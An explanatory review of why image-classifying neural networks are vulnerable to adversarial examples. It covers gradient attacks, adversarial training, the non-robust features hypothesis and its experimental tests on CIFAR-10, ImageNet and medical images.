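# Why neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples: the open question of non-robust features and how hard it is

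## What adversarial examples are and what needs explaining

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, while a person would still judge it correctly. Most of the research concerns images. *Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Aleksander Mądry, gives a typical case. A neural network labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. After someone adds a noise-like pattern too faint to see, the network labels the photograph "airliner" with 99% confidence.

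The weakness matters for security because classifiers help recognise faces, detect malware and steer cars. After more than a decade of research, it still has no widely accepted explanation, according to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025). The best-known of several competing proposals is that networks rely on patterns in the data that are real but fragile.

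### The budget and the two accuracies

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. If x is the image and δ is the change made to it, an attack succeeds when the network's top class for x + δ is wrong and the size of δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

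A norm measures the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the list, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images. The most common choice for CIFAR-10 is an L∞ budget of 8/255, which *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) also uses. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower every value by at most 8, about 3% of the range.

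The budget only approximates which changes people fail to notice. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes its pixel values a great deal, yet it looks the same to a person. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues point out in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that the right set of allowed changes depends on the application. Small norm bounds have still become the standard benchmark, because they are easy to state and staying accurate within them is a fairly modest requirement.

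Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because leaving the image unchanged is within the budget, but it can be far lower. Salvatore and colleagues report an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

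Researchers cannot check every allowed change to an image. Even if its 3,072 numbers can change only by whole levels, a budget of 8 allows up to 17 values for each. Researchers therefore run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. As Salvatore and colleagues stress, this count is an upper bound on the number of robust images, because a better attack may succeed on some of the images counted.

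### The discovery

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, credit two groups with finding the effect independently in 2013, and Mądry lists related work going back to 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They began by assuming, as most people in computer vision would have, that a network that generalises well to new photographs would also correctly classify a photograph that differs imperceptibly from one it already gets right.

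To test this, they took an image, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change (in L2 distance) that would make the network output that label. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine that balanced the size of the change against the network's loss on the wrong label, a number measuring how badly the output fits that label. The search succeeded on every sample they tried for every network they studied. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled their altered photographs "ostrich", whatever the originals showed. The average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

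Random noise does much less damage than adversarial changes of the same size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so heavy (a standard deviation of 1 on that same scale) that people could hardly read the digits, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The damage therefore comes from the direction of the change, not its size. In his notes *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2018), the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes a defence that adds random noise to an adversarial image. Because adversarial changes are a very particular set, the noise typically moves the image out of that set and back to its correct class.

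Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool others, which suggests they are not just an accident of that network's training. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000, trained two differently shaped networks on the first half, and trained a third on the second half. They then tested the other two networks on adversarial examples made for the first. The second network misclassified 26.2% of them and the third 5.9%, compared with roughly 2.5% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size still had almost no effect.

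This tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another is called transfer. It was modest at the smallest sizes, perhaps because the search stops as soon as the image crosses the first network's boundary. But a rate of 43% on a network that shared no training images with the first is hard to attribute to chance.

### Following the gradient

The search in the 2013 paper was slow. Later attacks are much simpler and adapt the method used to train networks. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed a little, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss.

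The cheapest version comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who called it the fast gradient sign method. With θ for the weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss, the change is

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

Every colour value moves by the whole budget in the direction that increases the loss. A single gradient computation gives the direction for every value.

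A stronger attack takes many small steps. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard tool, goes as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move each value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
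4. Pull back any value that has strayed further than ε from the original image.
5. Repeat from the second step.

The extra steps make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attack, with a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step method, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. Using only the one-step test would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten points.

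To test how close the attack comes to the worst possible change, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around the same image. The final loss barely varied between runs, which suggests that methods of this type will not do much better. The researchers conceded that there could be isolated, more damaging changes that such methods would not find.

Weak attacks, on the other hand, can make a defence appear to reach an impossible accuracy. The same paper cites an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at a budget of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell the images apart.

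### The linear explanation

Researchers first guessed that adversarial examples were caused by the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

Their argument begins with the simplest possible classifier, one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Add a change δ to the input x and the score becomes

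w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ.

The attacker wants to make w·δ as large as possible without changing any input by more than ε. To do this, the attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers each input that has a negative weight by ε. Each change then adds ε times the absolute value of the weight to the score, so none of them cancel. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the score rises by ε·m·n.

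A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, the product of these three numbers is roughly 0.96, which is the total change in the score. Each input shifts the score by only about 0.0003 on average, but all the shifts are in the same direction. If the classifier converts its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, this change lowers the probability of the right class from, for example, 62% to 38%.

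Now let the signs be random. About half the contributions are positive and half negative, and they mostly cancel. The typical size of what remains grows with the square root of n instead of n. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.01, it comes to about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than the aligned change, and the image at 62% moves by less than half a percentage point. The gap widens with the number of inputs:

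| Inputs | Shift when signs match the weights | Typical shift with random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 784 (an MNIST digit) | 0.25 | 0.009 |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | 0.96 | 0.017 |
| 150,528 (a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels) | 47 | 0.12 |

(The table holds the weights at 0.01 to isolate the effect of dimension; a real model with more inputs would normally have smaller weights.)

This explains the odd contrast with random noise in the 2013 experiments, and Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated it directly on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The matching-signs attack raised the error rate to 99% with a budget of 0.25, which is large but leaves MNIST digits readable. Deep networks are not linear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. The fast gradient sign method treats the network as linear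 near the image. At the same budget, it made a deeper network misclassify 89.4% of test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) described this as the generally accepted account, then disputed it. It has not held up as a complete explanation. A shift of 0.96 flips the label only if the image's score was less than 0.96 from the boundary, and that score is itself a sum over 3,072 inputs. If the evidence for the correct label grows with the number of inputs as fast as the attack does, high dimension alone gives the attacker no advantage. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) summarizes the empirical objection that linear classifiers often resist these attacks, and that where an attack does succeed, the change looks very different from the ones that fool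 deep networks.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linear account directly. Many networks divide their input space into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the linear account were literally true, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. They did not, and the path between them crossed more borders than a path in a random direction. This rules out exact linearity around the image, but it is weaker evidence against a looser version of the account, since a function can bend many times and still rise steadily. The account's point about addition still holds, and later explanations mostly rely on it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, changes too small to matter individually can add up to a large effect if someone chooses their directions.

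### Training against the attack

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

E stands for the average over images x and their correct labels y. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the most damaging change within the budget, given the current weights. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights for which even that change does little harm. If training brought the whole expression close to zero, no change within the budget would fool the model, whatever method the attacker used.

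In practice, training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, the program uses projected gradient descent to find a damaging change, adds it to the images, and updates the weights on the altered images with their original, correct labels. For the next batch, it computes new changes against the updated weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is found exactly. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the loss still falls steadily. With a seven-step attack, training needs about eight times as many gradient computations as ordinary training.

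Adversarial training needs a strong inner attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with the one-step method at large budgets, the networks learned to handle only the narrow set of changes that method produces and had no robustness against the many-step attack. The network also has to be big enough. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task well assigned every image to the same class when trained against a strong attack.

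With a wide network and a seven-step attack, adversarial training reached the CIFAR-10 figures given above, 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% clean accuracy. Adversarial training therefore made the network much more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by about eight points, and the network still misclassified more than half of the test images under attack. Later work has improved on this, though Salvatore and colleagues judge that networks remain nowhere near as robust as human vision.

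### Three separate questions

Discussions of adversarial examples often conflate three questions: why they exist, why they transfer, and how to remove them. These are worth separating because an answer to one may not answer the others. Mądry's slides separate a similar set, with "why does robust training work?" as the third question.

The linear account does not by itself explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. The sum ε·m·n concerns a single model's weights, and it would hold even if every network had different weak directions, in which case adversarial examples would be everywhere but none would transfer. To explain transfer, Goodfellow and colleagues also had to assume that models trained on the same task end up with similar weights. They tested this by comparing the wrong classes that different models chose. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both got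 an adversarial digit wrong, the linear classifier picked the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time. When a deliberately nonlinear model took the linear classifier's place, the two matched 54.3% of the time. These results partly support the assumption, and the researchers did not claim that it covered every case.

Even a correct explanation of adversarial examples may not show how to remove them. If too much linearity is the cause, more nonlinear models should be more robust. Goodfellow and colleagues tried several, but those nonlinear enough to resist attack could not fit their training data well. Adversarial training partly works, although researchers do not agree on the cause. Its success still narrows the possible explanations, because whatever the cause is, training on worst-case changes must reduce it without eliminating it.

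The explanations on offer differ in which of the three questions they answer best. All of them have to fit the following facts.

- Changes far too small for a person to notice are enough to make an ordinary network misclassify almost any image.
- An adversarial example made for one network often fools others, including networks with a different design or different training images.
- Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy.
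- The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, drawn as a picture, looks like noise for an ordinary network and looks meaningful to people for a robust one.
- The vulnerability has persisted as models and their training sets have grown far larger.

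## The view that networks use real but fragile patterns in the data

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights only to improve accuracy. If a faint texture in the pixels helps to separate cats from dogs, the network learns to use it, even if no person could see it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that standard image collections contain many such patterns, that networks rely on them because they help predict the correct label, and that attackers fool networks by changing these patterns to match a different label. On this view, the network that labels a pig "airliner" is working as trained, because the altered photograph contains patterns that usually appear in pictures of airliners.

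If networks owe part of their accuracy to real but fragile patterns in the data, making them robust means giving up some patterns that help accuracy. Most earlier explanations treated adversarial examples as aberrations caused by overfitting or by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If those explanations were complete, better training methods might remove adversarial examples without reducing accuracy.

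### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. It might measure how furry the animal is, or it might be a weighted sum of pixels that means nothing to a person. They rescale every feature to have mean zero and variance one over the data, which makes features comparable, and then define three properties:

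- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ. The product is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign, so this is a minimum correlation with the correct label.
- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ. The correlation has to stay positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image.
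- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. Under attack, it points on average to the wrong class.

The definitions depend on the budget. A feature that is robust against tiny changes may be non-robust against slightly larger ones.

In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the class from the sign of the total. The last layer of a neural network works the same way. Ordinary training lowers the loss by giving weight to any feature that correlates with the label, robust or not. Adversarial training shrinks the weight of a feature that the attacker can reverse, because relying on that feature raises the loss.

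### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues had already built an artificial task that shows how a fragile feature can be the best one available. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. One strong input equals the label with probability 95% and has the opposite sign otherwise. The many weak inputs are independent random numbers, each with variance 1 and a small mean with the same sign as the label.

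Suppose a classifier has 100 weak inputs, each with a mean of 0.3. Any one of them has the correct sign only 62% of the time. Their average also has a mean of 0.3, but its standard deviation is 1/√100 = 0.1. The average has the wrong sign only when it falls more than three standard deviations below its mean, so a classifier that uses it is right 99.87% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change every input by up to 0.6. Shifting each weak input by 0.6 against the label moves the mean of their average from 0.3 to −0.3. The standard deviation of the average stays at 0.1, so the accuracy of a classifier that uses it falls to 0.13%. The attack can at most shrink the strong input from 1 to 0.4, which doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only the strong input is still 95% accurate.

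The attack becomes less noticeable as the number of weak inputs grows. With 10,000 of them, a mean of 0.03 is enough for the same 99.87% accuracy, and shifting each input by 0.06 reverses the result. As in the linear account, many tiny changes add up, but here the weights reflect real information about the label, so a classifier that ignores these inputs loses accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can be both accurate and robust on this task. Suppose a classifier has a clean accuracy of 99%. In 5% of cases, the strong input points to the wrong class while the weak inputs, taken together, point to the right one. The classifier is wrong in only 1% of all cases, so it must follow the weak inputs in at least four-fifths of these conflicts. An attacker can shift the weak inputs so that the 95% of cases in which the strong input is right look exactly like conflicts. The classifier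 still follows the weak inputs at least four-fifths of the time, which now makes it wrong. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. At a clean accuracy of 96%, the same reasoning gives a limit of 76%.

The limit follows from the task itself, so more data would not help, but the training method does matter. Tsipras and colleagues proved that when the weak inputs are slightly more informative, ordinary training of a standard type of linear classifier gives clean accuracy above 99% but robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training gives 95% on both.

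Their experiments on real images partly fit this picture. When they trained networks on only a few MNIST images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, as extra training data would. The benefit shrank with more images, and on the full training set the adversarially trained networks were less accurate than ordinary ones. They also trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored every pixel below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier.

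The proof assumes that no feature is both robust and almost perfectly accurate. This may not hold for photographs, since people seem to recognise objects both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below networks on some benchmarks, possibly because human vision ignores brittle features. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar artificial task for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Ordinary training still finds a fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds the robust one. Non-robust features can therefore cause adversarial examples even when a classifier could be robust without losing accuracy.

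### What non-robust features can look like

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such features in the simplest possible setting, the weighted sums of pixels that separate trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. For a weighted sum, the correlation that survives an attack has an exact formula:

E[y · f(x)] − ε · r

Here r is the largest change in the weighted sum that one unit of budget can produce, divided by the sum's standard deviation across the images. A feature is fragile if an attacker can change its value by much more than it normally varies between natural images.

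Goh first split the images into their singular vectors, a standard set of uncorrelated patterns that range from coarse to fine. The fine patterns were less robust than the coarse ones but also less useful. No single pattern was both useful and fragile. Goh then built useful, fragile features out of these patterns in two ways.

In the first, he took all the patterns below a certain level of robustness, gave each the sign that matched the label, and added them up. Each pattern alone barely predicts the label, but the sum is useful and still fragile. This is the mechanism that Tsipras and colleagues described, found here in real photographs.

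In the second, he mixed a robust, useful pattern with a fragile, useless one. Suppose the robust pattern has a correlation of 0.9 with the label, of which an attack removes 0.1, and the fragile pattern has no correlation with the label, but an attack can move it by 10. A mix of 0.8 times the robust pattern and 0.6 times the fragile one still has variance one. Its correlation with the label is 0.72, and an attack removes about 6. The mix meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although its fragile part carries no information about the label.

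The definition of Ilyas and colleagues does not separate these two cases, and Goh called a better definition an open problem. The difference matters for the whole proposal because a network that relied on mixed features could discard the fragile part without losing accuracy, whereas discarding a sum of weak but real patterns would make it less accurate. The evidence that real networks use fragile but informative patterns has to come from experiments.

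### Removing fragile features from the training images

In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images and left the training method alone. They used CIFAR-10 and proceeded as follows:

1. Train a network adversarially, with an L2 budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training image x with label y, and choose another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Adjust the pixels of the starting image over 1,000 steps of gradient descent, so that the robust network's final features (the numbers it computes just before its output) come close to those for x.
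4. Save the result with the label y.
5. Do this for every training image, then train a new network on the saved images in the ordinary way.

An L2 budget of 0.5 is small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, it allows each to change by about 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

The saved image has roughly the same robust features as x. Anything else in it comes from the randomly chosen starting image, which has no connection with the label y, so the new network gains nothing from learning it. Ilyas and colleagues called the result a "robustified" training set. As a control, they built a second set in the same way from an ordinary network's features. They tested every network on normal CIFAR-10 test images:

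| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on the set made with a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on the set made with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row was trained without adversarial examples, yet it correctly classified almost half of the test images under attack at the smaller budget. The control network did not match this, so altering the images does not by itself produce robustness. Ilyas and colleagues also ran attacks of up to 2,500 steps to check that the original attack was not too weak, and accuracy fell by no more than two points. The result also held for networks of a different design from the one used to make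 the images.

Only part of the robustness carried over to the new network. At a budget of 0.25, its robust accuracy was 77.33% on its altered training images, 62.49% on test images altered in the same way and 48.27% on normal test images. Some of the loss therefore comes from imperfect generalisation and some from the difference between altered and normal images.

At larger budgets, the effect nearly disappears. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and tested at the common L∞ budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy was 61.6% with adversarial training but 2.0% with ordinary training on a robustified set. They attribute the gap to non-robust features that remain in the altered images. This is plausible, because Ilyas and colleagues could not remove such features directly and had to assume that matching the robust network's features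 would leave all other features unrelated to the label. The experiment does show that changing the training images alone can make a network more robust, though the changed images may still contain non-robust features.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The second experiment tests whether a network can learn from fragile features alone. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network and then attacked every image in its training set. For each image they chose a target class, ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent to make the network output that class, and saved the altered image with the target class as its label. For CIFAR-10, they limited the change to each image to an L2 norm of 0.5. A picture that still looked like a cat to people might now have the label "ship". They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on normal images with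 correct labels.

They chose the target classes in two ways. In the random set, each image gets a class drawn at random, so its visible content has almost no relation to its label. In the deterministic set, each image gets the class after its own in the list of classes, so all cats might become "deer" and all deer "dog". The visible content then predicts the label, but a network that learned from the visible shapes would call every real cat a deer and get every test image wrong.

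Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the classes of the large ImageNet photograph collection into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird". The budget there was 3, because the images are larger. The new networks had these clean accuracies on normal test images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
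| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, deterministic target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The networks also scored 55% (random) and 44% (deterministic) on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of test images, so the result does not depend on the original test images.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain the inference by describing two possible worlds. In one, the first network relies heavily on a signal unrelated to the class of a natural image, and the attacker exploits this. A second network trained on the attacker's images would learn the same signal and do badly on normal photographs. In the other world, which fits the result, the attacker changes patterns that do indicate the class, so the second network can use what it learns on normal photographs.

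The deterministic set also addresses Goh's mixed features. An attack on such a feature reverses only the fragile, useless part, so the robust part would still match the original class. The new network would learn to associate that robust part with the wrong label and would have poor test accuracy. Its accuracy was 43.7%, which, as Goh acknowledged, means that the attack reversed something informative.

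The deterministic set also helps rule out the possibility that the network is learning from robust features. A small change cannot reverse a robust feature, but it can push one slightly towards the target class. In the random set, robust features start out unrelated to the labels, so this slight push could be enough to learn from. Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that it explains some of the accuracy. In the deterministic set, robust features already point strongly towards the wrong answer, and a slight push does not change that.

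Ilyas and colleagues compared the influence of the two kinds of feature by testing the network trained on the deterministic set against both the correct labels and the shifted ones. Its predictions matched the correct labels on 43.7% of the test images and the shifted labels on 16.2%, so the fragile patterns had more influence than the visible ones. The researchers then made a new deterministic set by attacking a robust network instead of the ordinary one. Small changes rarely alter a robust network's output, so these images contained few reversed patterns. The network trained on them learned to associate the visible shapes with the wrong labels, and its predictions matched the correct labels on 5.8% of test images and the shifted labels on 65.5%.

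Other researchers have confirmed the basic finding. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both initially sceptical, independently rebuilt the experiment. Nakkiran found that it worked under many variations, and in 2026 Crawford and colleagues obtained above-chance accuracy from both kinds of set. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the finding. In the 2019 discussion, for instance, Eric Wallace showed that networks can also learn from mislabelled images that involve no attack.

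### Why adversarial examples transfer

If fragile features are patterns in the data, networks that train on similar data should tend to learn the same ones. An attack that reverses those patterns to fool one network would then fool others too. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues could fool a network that shared no training images with the one they attacked, since both sets of images came from the same source. It also gives a reason why separately trained models end up alike, which the linear account had to assume.

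Ilyas and colleagues tested a consequence of this idea by training networks of five different designs on the deterministic set made with a ResNet-50. A design that learns well from this set must be good at picking up the features that the ResNet-50 uses, so ordinary networks of that design should be easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. These attacks did fool ordinary networks more often when their design had scored higher after training on the altered images.

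Five designs are a small sample, and a correlation between them could have other causes. Nakkiran (2019) gives stronger support because he varied transfer on purpose. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, he constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer, and new networks could not learn to classify normal images from them.

### A model that can be solved exactly

Ilyas and colleagues studied fragile features mathematically using a task with two overlapping clouds of points. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each point x comes from a normal distribution with mean y·μ and covariance Σ, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. The most accurate classifier predicts that y is the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. The factor Σ⁻¹ divides by the variance, so directions in which the points vary little get a large weight.

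In an example with two inputs, the first has mean ±1 and variance 1, and the second has mean ±0.2 and variance 0.01, which is a standard deviation of 0.1. The second is the better predictor because its mean is two standard deviations from zero, while the mean of the first is only one. Dividing each mean by its variance gives weights of 1/1 = 1 and 0.2/0.01 = 20. But an attacker who can move a point by a distance of 0.4 can change the second input from 0.2 to −0.2, while the same change only lowers the first from 1 to 0.6.

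Ilyas and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. For the classifier, the size of a change depends on the natural spread of the data, so 0.4 along the second input is very large, at four standard deviations. The attacker's budget is set in plain distance, so 0.4 counts the same in every direction. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a fixed total variance, an attacker can add the least loss when the data spread equally in all directions and the two measures agree.

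They also derived what adversarial training does in this model. It learns the correct means but replaces each variance s with a larger one,

s/2 + c + √(c·s + s²/4),

where c is zero when there is no attacker and grows with the budget. The added amount matters most where s is small. Take c = 0.1 for illustration. The first variance rises from 1 to 1.19, and the second from 0.01 to 0.137. The following figures come from putting these values into the model:

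| | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 and 20 | 98.7% | 8.9% |
| Adversarial training | 0.84 and 1.46 | 90.8% | 70.4% |

An adversarially trained model still uses the second input but relies on it much less. Clean accuracy drops by eight points, and robust accuracy rises by more than sixty.

The model could also explain the difference in gradients. A linear classifier's gradient points in the direction of its weights. That direction is about 76 degrees from the line joining the centres of the two clouds after ordinary training, and about 49 degrees after adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues proved a general version of this for the worst-case position of the centres. Tsipras and colleagues had seen something similar in image networks. The gradients of robust networks highlighted edges and other visible parts of the object.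 When the researchers let attacks on these networks make very large changes, the altered images often looked to people like members of another class.

The model consists of two normal distributions and a linear classifier, which are far simpler than photographs and deep networks. It shows that one cause could produce the vulnerability, the loss of accuracy and the change in gradients together, but it cannot show that this is the cause in real networks.

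### Fragile features in medical images

Most of this evidence comes from everyday photographs, so fragile patterns might be a quirk of how people collected those datasets. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in five datasets from MedMNIST, a family of small medical image datasets that includes tissue slides, X-rays, CT scans and ultrasound.

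They followed the random version of the relabelling experiment. For each collection, they trained a network and attacked the training images it classified correctly, using an L∞ budget of 4/255. They then relabelled these images with randomly chosen target classes and trained a second network on the result. To a radiologist, the new training set would look unchanged apart from its wrong labels. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, because some classes have many more images than others.

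The second network scored well above chance on all five collections. It reached 59.24% accuracy on PathMNIST (tissue slides), where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), where guessing would give 50%. Since Mouton and colleagues chose the targets at random, some of this accuracy may come from the slight push to robust features that Goh identified.

They also trained networks adversarially to test the effect of relying mainly on robust features. Balanced accuracy on normal test images fell from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST and from 82.90% to 72.60% on OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans. Across the five collections, the drop ranged from about 2 to 12 percentage points. Under a strong set of attacks, the ordinary networks scored essentially zero, while the adversarially trained ones scored between 57% and 74%.

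The result reversed when Mouton and colleagues degraded the test images with blur, noise, contrast changes and similar corruptions. Adversarially trained networks did better on every collection except PneumoniaMNIST. On PathMNIST the ordinary network scored 24.89% and the adversarially trained one 45.78%, and on OctMNIST they scored 27.72% and 60.90%. Fragile features seem to help a network on images like those it trained on and to hurt it on images of a different quality, which matters for hospitals whose scanners differ. The experiments covered only artificial corruptions, images of 32 by 32 pixels and one type of network, so the size of the effect in clinical use is unknown.

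### What the proposal leaves open

Overfitting and other flaws can also produce adversarial examples, although the title of the 2019 paper reads like a claim that adversarial examples are never bugs. In their replies to the discussion, Engstrom and colleagues, the same six researchers, said they had not meant that, and they accepted Nakkiran's non-transferring examples as a real case. They claim that fixing such flaws will not eliminate adversarial examples, because fragile features would still be useful to a network without those flaws.

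They also denied that the dataset is the only cause. A dataset may contain useful, non-robust features that some kinds of network never learn, so the design of the network may matter too. They did rule out the idea that any single ingredient of ordinary training, such as a particular architecture or optimisation method, makes networks vulnerable whatever the data. Networks with all the usual ingredients became partly robust when they trained on the robustified images.

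Whether a pattern counts as non-robust depends on which changes to the input are considered, and people chose those changes because they do not notice them. The task of predicting labels does not favour the patterns that people see. Ilyas and colleagues therefore concluded that robust networks will need human preferences built into their training, and that an explanation of an ordinary network which shows only human-recognisable patterns leaves out part of what the network uses.

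## The view that the fault lies in the classifier's decision regions

A classifier assigns a class to every possible grid of pixels. Almost all of these grids look like static, but ordinary training corrects the classifier's answers only on photographs. Several research groups think adversarial examples arise because of how the network divides the rest of the space into classes, which leaves nearly every photograph close to the region of a wrong class. On this view, adversarial examples can exist even if the data contain no fragile patterns.

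### Attacks that work on one network only

Nakkiran made his non-transferring adversarial examples to show that some attacks exploit an accident in one network's decision regions. He suspected that the gradient an ordinary attack follows mixes real patterns with quirks of the network. An attack that turns a dog into a "plane", for instance, might use a real pattern by making the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky.

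To cancel the real patterns, he trained ten more networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, each from different random starting weights. His attack then looks for a change that makes this sum small:

L(f, x, t) + average over the ten networks fᵢ of L(fᵢ, x, y)

Here f is the network under attack, t is the target class and y is the correct class. The first term pushes f towards "plane", and the second keeps the other ten networks at "dog". Adding blue sky would reduce the first term but increase the second, so the attack has to find changes that affect f alone.

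Nakkiran tested the results on a newly trained network that was not one of the ten. An attack succeeds if the network outputs the target class.

| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

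He also used his images in the deterministic relabelling experiment. With ordinary L∞ attacks, the new network's predictions matched the correct labels on 23.7% of normal test images and the shifted labels on 40.4%. With his attacks, the figures were 2.5% and 75.9%. The new network had learned to connect the visible shapes with the shifted labels, and almost nothing that helped it classify real photographs correctly.

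The second term may also strengthen the patterns of the original class, which would make the visible content easier to learn. But that cannot explain why the attacked network misclassifies these images. Other networks with the same design and training data classify them correctly, so these adversarial examples must be mistakes caused by the particular weights of one network.

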